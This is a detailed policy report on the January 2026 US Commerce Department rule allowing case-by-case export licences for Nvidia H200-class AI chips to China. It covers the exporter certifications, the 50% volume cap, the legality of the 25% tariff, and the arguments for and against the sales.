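# The January 2026 US rule on licensing Nvidia H200-class chips for China

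## What the January 2026 rule changed and what a licence requires

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, changed how it reviews applications to sell certain artificial-intelligence chips to China. Until then BIS had applied a presumption of denial, refusing a licence unless the applicant overcame a strong default against it. BIS now reviews applications for chips in the Nvidia H200 class case by case, with no default answer, provided the exporter meets a list of conditions. A separate tariff of 25% of the chips' value applies when they pass through the United States.

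AI chips are processors that do enormous numbers of simple calculations at once, which is most of the work in training and running an AI model. Developers link thousands of them in data centres, so the stock of chips in a country limits how many large models its companies can train and how many customers they can serve. The law firm Morrison Foerster recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has expanded its controls irregularly since October 2022 to keep Chinese companies from getting the computing power needed for the most advanced military and civilian models.

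Nvidia had continued to sell China a weaker chip, the H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped those sales, and sales of a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, by requiring licences. In August it let both companies resume sales if they gave the government 15% of the revenue, which the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, described as in effect an export tax. President Trump said he wanted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to "pay us as a country something", as quoted by the lawyer Vivian Dong in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026). In mid-August the Commerce Department was still working out the legal details, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already called the deal a "beta test" that might spread to other industries (Fortune, 2025).

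On 8 December 2025 Trump extended the idea to a much stronger chip, the H200. The government's share would rise to 25%, and Nvidia could ship the chip to "approved customers" in China, a phrase that the law firm ArentFox Schiff highlights in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. AMD and Intel would get the same terms. BIS issued its rule on 13 January 2026, and it took effect two days later.

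### Which chips and which sales qualify

To qualify under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip must have both a total processing performance (TPP) of less than 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth of less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is the chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used. For example, a chip that performs 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. Total DRAM bandwidth is the rate at which the chip exchanges data with its memory. *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, joins the two limits with "or", which would let in a chip that met only one, but the regulation uses "and".

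The H200 is well below the rule's performance limits. The accompanying tariff covers two narrow performance bands, which the law firm White & Case, in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, takes to be aimed at the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200's band runs from 14,000 to 17,500 TPP and from 4,500 to 5,000 GB/s, and the MI325X's from 20,800 to 21,100 TPP and from 5,800 to 6,200 GB/s. BIS names the MI325X as an example of a chip below its limits, so the chip's TPP must be between 20,800 and the limit of 21,000, a margin of less than 1%.

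Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200's Hopper, are far over the rule's limit on total processing performance (TPP). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 Blackwell B200s, because both use the same memory, and that each H200 exported means losing B200s with 1.7 times its processing performance. These estimates imply that a B200 is about 2.3 times as powerful as an H200 (1.7 divided by 0.75), which puts its TPP somewhere between 32,000 and 40,000.

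The case-by-case policy applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips that reach China from any other country, whether as re-exports or directly from a foreign factory, and for transfers from one holder to another inside China. It also kept the presumption for sales to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, such as a data centre in Malaysia with a parent in Beijing. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States before sending them to a Chinese customer if it wants case-by-case review.

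An exporter that cannot give the required certifications may still apply, but BIS will review the application under a presumption of denial, as it did before the rule. BIS and the other reviewing agencies can refuse any application, even a complete one. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

### What the exporter has to certify

The exporter reports how many units of the chip it has shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States, provides the chip's technical specifications, and explains any changes to them since launch. According to BIS's summary of the rule, the chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out.

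The next certification protects American buyers. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay any existing or new order from a US customer, allowing for normal lead times. This covers all of the exporter's advanced chips, not only the model bound for China, so Nvidia must also show that US orders for its Blackwell chips will not be delayed. The exporter must also certify that making the chips for China will not divert foundry capacity (time on the production lines of a contract manufacturer such as TSMC) from similar or better chips for US users. This is hard to promise for the H200 because TSMC makes it with the same manufacturing process and advanced packaging as the Blackwell line, as the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out in *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026).

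The exporter must confirm that the chips will not go to military or military-intelligence users, or be used for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. No party to the sale may be on BIS's Entity List of restricted organisations or subject to certain Treasury sanctions. Being on the Pentagon's separate list of Chinese military companies does not by itself bar a firm from receiving a licence. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Tencent, one of the most likely buyers, is on that list.

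A company can also use a chip without possessing it, by renting time on it over the internet, and much of the paperwork concerns this remote access. The exporter must:

- confirm that no barred party will get remote access to the chips;
- send BIS a description of how the Chinese buyer screens its own customers;
- list every intended remote user that is located in, or has its headquarters or ultimate parent in, China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela;
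- verify, if the buyer rents out computing power, that neither the buyer nor its renters will pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed on the licence, unless BIS agrees;
- verify that they will not give barred parties remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run it. Read literally, the condition on weights would stop a renter from publishing a model for anyone to download, as DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have done. BIS does not address that case.

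These conditions went further than the general law at the time. Since 2009, BIS had held that providing computing power over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips it could not buy, as long as they were in a third country. BIS restricted this in November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to roughly 700 to 850 H200s. The bureau said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it aimed to prevent circumvention through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's list of the November changes does not include the January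 review policy.

The exporter also describes the physical security at the buyer's site. BIS reserves the right to check the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate, though critics doubt it can do much checking inside China.

Finally, before any shipment leaves the United States, an independent US laboratory must confirm that the chips match the specifications in the application. The laboratory may test a representative sample that it picks itself instead of every chip. It must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and not be controlled by China or any other country under a US arms embargo. It may hold no stake in any party to the sale and may earn nothing from the export except its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and an exporter using that laboratory then loses case-by-case review until the exporter names another.

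BIS wrote in its announcement of the rule, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), that the testing would verify a product's "performance and security". The regulation names only measurements of performance: processing power, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of the chip's connections to other chips. A laboratory could therefore certify a shipment without learning anything about who will use it.

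### The volume cap

BIS also capped exports of a product to China and Macau at 50% of the quantity the exporter has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. The count is cumulative, from the product's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the licence application.

China's allowance for each chip is half the number that US customers have received. If US customers have received 1 million of a chip, China's allowance is 500,000. If 300,000 have already gone to China, 200,000 remain, and if US customers then receive another 100,000, the allowance grows by 50,000. The rule counts each product separately, so unused allowance for one chip cannot go to another. A chip designed only for China has no US sales, so its allowance is zero.

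BIS worded the cap in terms of shipments in the preamble, which explains the rule, but in terms of aggregate TPP (the number of chips multiplied by the TPP of each) in the regulation itself. For a single product the two give the same answer, because the TPP per chip cancels out. They could differ if an exporter sold China a slowed-down version and counted it against US sales of the full-speed one. At half the TPP per chip, the same allowance would cover twice as many chips. The regulation seems to prevent this, since it identifies a product by its specifications, and a slower version would be a different product with no US sales of its own.

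The number of chips the cap allows depends on US sales, which outsiders have to estimate. CNAS used data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, showing that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips by the end of 2025, and estimated that 2 million of them were H200s. Epoch AI's figures also suggested that about 85% of the world's AI computing power outside China was in the United States. Applying that share gives 1.7 million H200s in American use and a ceiling of half that, 850,000, for China. Including AMD's MI325X brings the total to the computing power of about 890,000 H200s.

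The Council on Foreign Relations estimated around 1 million H200s by treating the whole 2 million as US sales. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated up to 900,000 H200-equivalents before any future US sales. CNAS expects future US sales to add little because American buyers have moved on to newer chips. The estimates are close, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they share much of their basis.

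A larger uncertainty is which chips BIS will license. The rule also covers less advanced chips such as Nvidia's H100, the H200's predecessor. CNAS left these out of its main figure because it assumed the administration would approve only chips on which it collects the 25%. CNAS calculates that the ceiling would rise to the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s if BIS licensed everything eligible.

The government can also raise or lower the ceiling by revising the rule, or approve exports beyond it. In March 2026 officials were discussing a further limit of 75,000 chips for each Chinese buyer, including AMD's MI325 chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). Under that limit, twelve buyers would be needed to use up an allowance of 850,000. These figures are limits, not sales forecasts. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department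 official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*.

### The 25% charge and whether it is legal

The rule contains no revenue share. The 25% is an import tariff on chips in the two performance bands described above. It comes from a proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), that Trump signed on 14 January, the day after BIS issued the rule. The proclamation exempts chips for use in US data centres, research, start-ups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector, and for any other use that the Commerce Secretary finds helpful to the American supply chain.

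The testing requirement makes chips bound for China subject to the tariff. Nvidia has to bring them from Taiwan into the United States for laboratory testing, and because they are not staying, no exemption applies. Importers who re-export goods can often reclaim the duty, a refund known as drawback, but Trump ruled that out for these chips. On a shipment with a customs value of $100 million, the exporter pays a nonrefundable $25 million. White & Case concluded that the tariff would be unlikely to apply to chips not destined for re-export.

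One objection to that outcome is that the government is taxing exports under another name. The Export Clause of the US Constitution forbids the government to tax goods exported from any state. Dong argues that courts judge a tax by how it operates, not by its label, and that a compulsory stop for testing is an integral part of exporting. She cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a stamp tax on marine insurance for export shipments because insurance was also integral to exporting. The Court allows user fees that pay for a government service, but the fee must have some relation to the service, and a percentage of the chips' value has no relation to the cost of reviewing a licence.

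The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, on which the rule rests, separately provides that "no fee may be charged in connection with" a licence application. The Congressional Research Service says in *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) that this wording arguably covers a fee imposed under another statute, as here, but that no court appears to have interpreted it.

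The government says this is an import tariff, which Congress has authorised. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. In the proclamation, Trump cited a Commerce Department finding that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it requires, and argued that the tariff would encourage domestic production. The Supreme Court has read Section 232 broadly. In 1976 it held that the section permits licence fees on imports, and in February 2026, while striking down tariffs Trump had imposed under a different law, it observed that Section 232 does authorise duties. The Congressional Research Service says defenders could also argue that the tariff might apply to some chips imported for domestic use, and that it would not apply to a chip made in the United States and sold to China.

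The breadth of the exemptions weakens those points. The tariff is meant to reduce American dependence on foreign chips, but it exempts nearly every foreign chip that Americans use and applies to chips that enter the country only because BIS requires them to. The timing is also awkward, because Trump announced the 25% on 8 December 2025, two weeks before the Commerce Secretary sent him the report that the tariff is supposed to act on.

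Clark Packard of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Reason (2025) that the earlier 15% arrangement for the H20 was probably legal under Peck v. Lowe, a 1918 case in which the Supreme Court upheld an income tax on a company whose main business was exporting. But that was a general tax on all corporate income, and a charge on two companies' sales to one country is hard to describe that way. The government had a better argument because Nvidia shipped the H20 from Taiwan, and some cases suggest that the Export Clause protects only goods leaving the United States. The government gave up that argument for the H200 by sending the chips through the United States, which made an import tariff possible but also made the chips US exports.

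A court may not settle the matter soon, because a plaintiff has to show a concrete injury. A Cato Institute commentary predicted that the 15% charge was probably here to stay and described this requirement as the main obstacle to a ruling. Dong disagrees, and lists cloud companies that could lose Chinese customers, American buyers who face longer waits for chips, and states that would collect less corporate tax from Nvidia. The chipmakers who pay the charge have the clearest injury but little reason to sue, since the government could respond to a defeat by refusing the licences. Two Nvidia shareholders went to a Delaware state court in January 2026, arguing that the law forbids payment for an export licence, but they asked for access to the company's records rather than an end to the charge.

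## The case for selling H200-class chips to China

The Trump administration and Nvidia both argue that the United States gains more by supplying part of China's demand for AI chips than by supplying none of it. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the January rule, it presented the change as a way to strengthen national security, and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that sales under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Supporters offer several arguments that rest on different assumptions, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

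### Keeping Chinese developers on American technology

AI developers usually program chips through libraries and tools, and most of those for Nvidia's chips depend on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A Chinese company that has written its training code for CUDA has to rewrite and retune much of it to switch to Ascend chips from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, and its engineers have to learn new tools.

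Supporters of the sales want to keep it hard for Chinese developers to switch away from Nvidia. They argue that as long as these developers can buy Nvidia chips, they will keep writing for CUDA, and each year of work will make switching harder. Huawei would also have fewer outside programmers finding faults in its software, and Washington would keep the power to cut off something China needs. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, defending sales of the H20 on CNBC in July 2025, said the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

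Huang also argues that selling chips to China helps Nvidia compete in other countries. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that Chinese companies publish many of the models that developers elsewhere download and build on. The spread of these models brings Nvidia customers if they run best on its hardware, but if DeepSeek and others tune them for Huawei first, buyers outside China will have a reason to choose Huawei.

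The case for selling the chips assumes that Beijing will let Chinese companies remain dependent on American technology. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks it will not. In a January 2026 essay quoted in AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), he wrote that China is set on building its own chip industry whatever the United States sells, that this will take many years, and that American chips would give China "a big boost during that time". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser and a leading advocate of the sales, had already conceded part of the point. Days after Trump announced the H200 decision in December 2025, he told Bloomberg that China seemed to be rejecting the chips because it wanted independence in semiconductors.

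Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial research firm Gavekal, compared Nvidia's approach to a drug dealer's, which is to hook the customer and then use the power this brings. But the argument is in tension with itself, because each time Washington uses that power, it gives Chinese buyers a reason to find another supplier. Washington had already used it in April 2025, when it stopped H20 sales to China. Selling chips to China was also not the only way to keep its developers on CUDA, because they could rent Nvidia chips in other countries until BIS restricted the practice in November 2026.

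### Huawei's protected market

A ban on American chips also removes Huawei's strongest competitor from its home market. Chinese companies that would have preferred Nvidia have to buy Huawei's chips. The revenue pays for better designs, large orders bring down the cost of each chip, and engineers learn from customers' complaints what to fix. Once the chips are good enough, Huawei can sell them abroad. The Trump administration, led on this issue by Sacks, argued that shipping advanced chips to China would discourage Huawei and others from redoubling their efforts to catch up, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Chip Exports To China With Some Conditions*.

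Huang's main argument in his prepared remarks to two House committees on 1 December 2026 was that a protected Chinese market would let Huawei expand its scale, technologies and standards. He compared the danger to 5G mobile networks, where Huawei became a leading global supplier while the United States had no large manufacturer of its own. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he said, as EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reported.

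This argument holds only if Huawei is short of customers, and critics reply that it is short of chips instead. The United States and its allies restrict sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China, which limits how many good processors Chinese factories can produce. If Huawei can sell everything it makes, its sales will be the same whether or not Nvidia is allowed to compete. Chinese demand seemed large enough for both companies. When BIS issued the rule, Chinese technology companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s, nearly three times Nvidia's stock of 700,000.

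Supporters can answer that this is true only for a few years. Investors pay for new factories because they expect customers, so the size of the protected market today affects how many chips Huawei can make later. That is a reasonable point about the long run, but its importance depends on the controls on chipmaking machines, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 were crucial to keeping the American lead. Huawei cannot quickly turn money from a protected market into more production while those controls work, so the protected market becomes a bigger danger if they fail.

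The comparison with 5G has a weakness too. The United States can license Nvidia's sales to China, but it cannot make the Chinese government allow them. In August 2026 Nvidia told investors that the Chinese government had restricted H200 sales that the United States had licensed. Huawei can therefore have a protected market whether or not the United States permits the sales.

### Paying for American research

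Chip companies spend billions of dollars designing a new generation of chips before selling any, and extra sales then bring in money at little extra design cost. Losing a large market leaves less to spend on the next generation. In a November 2025 report, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation estimated that a complete break with China would cost American chip companies about $77 billion in sales in the first year and cut their research spending by about a quarter. The foundation is a Washington think tank that generally opposes broad limits on chip exports.

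That estimate covers every kind of semiconductor, so it is a poor guide to the effects of a ban on a few AI chips. It also depends on the assumption that research spending falls when sales do, which is doubtful for Nvidia. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia spent $12.9 billion on research and development and still made a profit of $72.9 billion. Even without its $17.1 billion in Chinese revenue that year, it could have paid for the same research several times over.

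This argument is stronger for AMD. In 2024 it spent about $6.5 billion on research out of revenue of $25.8 billion, and it expected the controls to cost it about $1.5 billion in sales in 2025. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that countries unable to fully adopt American technology would turn to alternatives, which would improve with use. Su accepted that national security required some controls and asked for a balance. But AMD, like Nvidia, has to pay the 25% charge on H200-class chips, and any part the companies cannot pass on to Chinese buyers reduces the money they have for research.

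### Selling an older generation

When Trump announced the H200 decision, he stressed that it excluded Blackwell chips, which American customers were already adopting, and Rubin, the next generation, which they would soon have. He said the exports would take place under conditions that allowed for "continued strong National Security". On this view, the United States can sell a chip that its own companies are moving on from, collect a share of the price, and stay ahead because its companies have better chips and more of them.

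Kessler made the general argument that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". A fixed performance limit gets stricter every year relative to the chips the industry sells. Supporters see little sense in restricting a chip that was the best in the world in 2024 as if it were still the best in 2026.

Critics reply that a chip should be judged by how much it improves on what China could otherwise get, not by its age. The H200 can be behind Blackwell and still be ahead of the chips that Huawei can supply in quantity. Developers can also make up for weaker chips by linking more of them, though this takes more electricity and equipment. The administration's standard has changed too. In July 2025 Lutnick defended H20 sales by saying that China was getting only America's fourth-best chip. Five months later Trump approved one that Reuters described as Nvidia's second most powerful.

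Huang would go further than the rule does. When House investigators asked him about selling Blackwell chips to China, he said it would be good for America, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). This is consistent with the argument for selling older generations, since Blackwell becomes an older generation once American companies have Rubin. The argument sets no fixed limit, because each new generation makes the one before it a candidate for sale.

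### Chips as a bargaining tool

China dominates the processing of rare earths, the metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and many other products, and in 2025 it restricted their export to put pressure on the United States. American officials responded partly by using chip controls as a bargaining tool. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2025 that the H20 controls had been a "negotiating chip" in that year's trade talks in Geneva and London, and Lutnick linked the return of H20 sales to a deal on magnets. The reasoning is that a government can get concessions in return for relaxing an export ban, but only if it is willing to relax it.

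This works only if Beijing wants the chips enough to give something up for them. Trump said that President Xi Jinping had "responded positively" to the H200 decision, but Trump's announcement included no Chinese concession, only the payment to the US government. China's later restrictions on the purchases suggest that the offer was worth less to Beijing than to Chinese companies. Opponents of the sales also argue that if the controls protect national security, trading them away gives China a reason to create new disputes and ask for more. An administration that thinks the chips are harmless can answer that it gave up nothing of value, but that would also mean it had little to bargain with.

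### How Nvidia argued its case during 2026

In January 2026, Nvidia said the rule "strikes a thoughtful balance that is great for America" and that the administration's critics were unintentionally helping foreign competitors on US restricted lists, a description that fits Huawei. It also said America should want its companies to compete for "vetted and approved" business that supports American jobs.

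In April, Patel argued to Huang that computing power determines how soon China can build and run models that can carry out serious cyberattacks, and that the United States needs such models first so it can repair its defences. Huang replied that China already had enough computing power for this. He said it has plenty of energy, many of the world's AI researchers and a large chip industry, and can use more of its own weaker chips where it lacks better ones. On his view, a ban would therefore make Nvidia lose the market without stopping the models. The orders for 2 million H200s weaken his argument, because companies with all the computing power they need would probably not have tried to buy so much more.

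By December, after reports that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips to China, Huang was defending the company as well as the policy. He still made the argument about Huawei to the House on 1 December, but accepted that national security required some limits on sales. In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee two days later, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he did not mention Huawei or ask for access to China. He offered three principles: the world's AI infrastructure should be built on American technology; America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country; and open models, which anyone can download, are important to American innovation. He wrote that the government sets policy and Nvidia's job is to comply, whatever the outcome. He added that until recently he had not seen "NVIDIA's place in geopolitics" clearly enough.

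Huang's spoken answers changed more than his principles. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he now told the senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by its Republican majority, adds that he was unaware of the Chinese military using Nvidia chips and deferred to the government on military uses.

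This weakens Nvidia's assurance that its customers are "vetted and approved", but it does not refute the arguments about CUDA or Huawei, which do not depend on who makes them. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, went further and accused Huang of lying to justify the sales, according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

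### Nvidia's objections to legislation

Nvidia has fought attempts to limit its sales by law. The GAIN AI Act, which senators tried to attach to the annual defence bill in 2025, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and certain other countries. Nvidia said the act would restrict competition worldwide to solve a problem that did not exist, because the company never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones. Huang said in December 2025 that the act would hurt the United States more than the Biden administration's abandoned plan to limit chip exports to most of the world. Congress left the act out of the final defence bill.

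A month later Nvidia welcomed a BIS rule that required it to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders, and by December 2026 Huang was telling senators that America should always come first. The company evidently accepts the principle. One important difference is that BIS can revise a rule or approve an exception, while a statute binds the agency until Congress acts again.

Nvidia has also opposed proposals to build remote shut-off switches into chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that such a switch would give hackers a permanent weakness to exploit and would damage trust in American technology. The company prefers monitoring software that it runs with its customers. In November 2026 it said it would use one such system, Fleet Intelligence, with foreign companies that rent out AI chips, covering more than 100,000 processors.

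The dispute has moved to this year's defence bill. Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen who questioned Huang in the House, want Congress to pass export-control legislation before the end of 2026. On the other side, in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress to protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry.

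### What Nvidia stood to earn

Huang told investors in May 2025 that the whole of China's AI market was worth $50 billion and "effectively closed to US industry". The H200 orders reported in December 2025, for 2 million chips at about $27,000 each, would alone be worth about $54 billion.

Nvidia could not have earned that much under the rule. CNAS estimated that the volume cap would allow 850,000 H200s, which would have brought in about $23 billion at the same price. The 25% charge would have taken up to $6 billion of this if Nvidia bore all of it and the customs value matched the price. The remaining $17 billion is about what Nvidia earned from all its sales to China in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025.

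Actual sales were far smaller. EconoTimes reports that H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter ending 26 July 2026, and that the company took a $0.4 billion charge related to the H200 in the first half of its fiscal year. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chip to China.

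## The case against the sales

Opponents of the sales agree that chips are the main thing China's AI developers lack. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, researchers, algorithms, applications and electricity, and is well behind only in computing hardware. But some opponents want to deny China every AI chip, while others would accept a small number. Some worry mainly about the Chinese military, and others about American buyers who have to wait for chips.

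### How much computing power the sales would add

The H200 has about six times the processing power of the H20, the best Nvidia chip that China could previously buy. It has 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's Ascend 910C, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP) in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). The gap with the 910C seems wider in use. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performed 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, which has the same processing power as the H200. Huawei does not plan to match the H200 before the end of 2027.

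The table compares exports at the volume cap with the chips China would make for itself in 2026, using estimates from CNAS, the Council on Foreign Relations, IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). The last row combines CNAS's figure for the cap with Epoch AI's later estimate of Huawei's output. All quantities are in H200 equivalents.

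| Source | Exports at the cap | China's own output in 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 890,000 | 390,000 | about 230% |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 1 million | 400,000 (implied) | 250% |
| IAPS | 890,000 | about 350,000 (implied) | over 250% |
| IFP | 787,000 to 1 million | about 250,000 (implied) | about 400% |
| Epoch AI | 890,000 (from CNAS) | 880,000 (Huawei only) | about 100% |

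CNAS based its figure on two forecasts of Huawei's output. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, because Huawei would run short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory used in most AI chips. Bloomberg expected 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a newer chip, the 910D, which CNAS assumed would match the H100. If an H200 has 32% more processing power than a 910C, each 910C counts as 0.76 of an H200. The two forecasts are then equivalent to 227,000 and 555,000 H200s, which average about 390,000. Adding 890,000 H200s would give China 3.3 times as much new computing power as it would otherwise have.

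Of the assumptions behind this result, the one about Huawei's output has the largest effect. Using SemiAnalysis's forecast alone, the increase would be about 390%, and using Bloomberg's alone, it would be 160%. Replacing CNAS's export figure with IFP's lowest or the Council's 1 million gives an increase between about 200% and 260%. If BIS also licensed H100s and the other eligible chips, the increase would rise to about 590%.

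Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output at more than twice CNAS's figure. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, half of them the new Ascend 950PR, which uses slower memory to avoid the shortage of high-bandwidth memory. The 950PR exchanges data with its memory at about a third of the H200's rate. This matters little when a model reads a user's prompt but a lot when it writes the answer, because the chip has to fetch the model's weights repeatedly. H200s would therefore add more than 100% to China's capacity for writing answers. But Epoch AI counts only Huawei, and including chips from other Chinese designers would lower the percentage.

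Epoch AI's figure is the better starting point because it includes a chip that Huawei was already mass-producing in early 2026, so "about double" is a safer description of the effect than "more than triple". Both figures are based on China receiving its full allowance.

### What would happen to the American lead

China would still be far behind the US even if the sales doubled its new computing power. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's 2026 output at the equivalent of 23 million H100s, about 26 times Huawei's. Adding 890,000 H200s to China's side would lower the ratio to about 13 to 1. CNAS, which opposes the sales, accepts that the American lead will widen if US computing power keeps tripling every year while exports to China stay fixed.

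The most alarming forecasts were reasonable warnings about an open market, but they predate the BIS rule and assume much larger sales than it allows. In December 2025 IFP estimated that the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if it exported nothing and nobody smuggled chips. With unlimited H200 sales, that advantage would fall below seven times, and almost to parity in the most extreme case. In McGuire's scenario, China buys 3 million H200s in one year, more than three times the rule's cap, and gets more computing power than it could make by itself until 2028 or 2029.

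A national total may also not show what a single company could do with the chips. IAPS calculates that 280,000 H200s, about a third of the cap, would give DeepSeek as much computing power as xAI's Colossus 2 data centre had in March 2026. With 100,000, it could in theory serve 800 million users a month. Companies also need chips for experiments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that OpenAI used most of its computing power for research in 2024. Better products bring in revenue, which pays for more chips. In March, US officials discussed a limit of 75,000 chips per buyer, which would have kept any one Chinese company well short of Colossus 2 unless it could pool chips with others.

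Supporters reply that the H200 is old. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation made this argument in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), rejecting the claim by some Democratic senators that the sales would "squander America's primary advantage in the AI race". But IFP estimated that a Chinese company could match the power of an American training cluster by using more H200s, for about 50% more money. When IFP wrote, Hopper chips were the main processors in 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters. By late 2026 that evidence was a year old and Blackwell chips had become more common, but the H200 was still ahead of Huawei's chips.

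The Council on Foreign Relations is more concerned that the government could extend the rule to newer chips. If the government applied the same 50% formula to Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell product, it could allow 2.5 million of them into China in 2027. The Council estimates that this would increase the computing power China installs that year by more than 1,000%.

### American buyers who have to wait

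IFP also objects that the sales could deprive American customers of chips, but it considers the chips Nvidia already has separately from those it would have to make. It found only weak public evidence that selling the existing stock to China would deprive Americans. Sales of H100s and H200s outside China had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. However, Nvidia was offering H200s to Chinese buyers for about $27,000, compared with $30,000 to $34,000 on the American open market, and some American companies might want them at the lower price.

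Unlike selling old stock, making new H200s for China would take materials from newer chips, because TSMC and the memory makers had sold most of their 2026 capacity. Nvidia made about 250,000 more H200s for China by early March, then moved the capacity to its next generation, Vera Rubin, while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. If BIS strictly enforced the certification about American supply, Nvidia could probably sell China its old stock but make very few more.

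### Military use

China's policy of "military-civil fusion" directs private companies to share technology with the armed forces, and Chinese law requires them to help the security services. CNAS cites a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that nearly three-quarters of the organisations that won several AI contracts from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. IAPS points to dozens of PLA tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models. The PLA wants to use AI for command and control, surveillance and battlefield decisions, and to make fake videos for psychological operations.

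Michael Horowitz, a technology specialist, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* that even a chip due to be obsolete in five years could matter in a war before then. He expects commercial competition in AI to last for decades, but says many American commanders believe Xi wants the ability to invade Taiwan by 2027.

Huang told CNN in July 2025 that the Chinese military would avoid American chips because it could not rely on a supply that Washington might cut off. That risk is a good reason for an army to keep Nvidia chips out of its weapons, but a weaker reason to avoid AI models that a civilian company has trained on them, because a trained model keeps working after the supply of chips stops and can run on Huawei chips.

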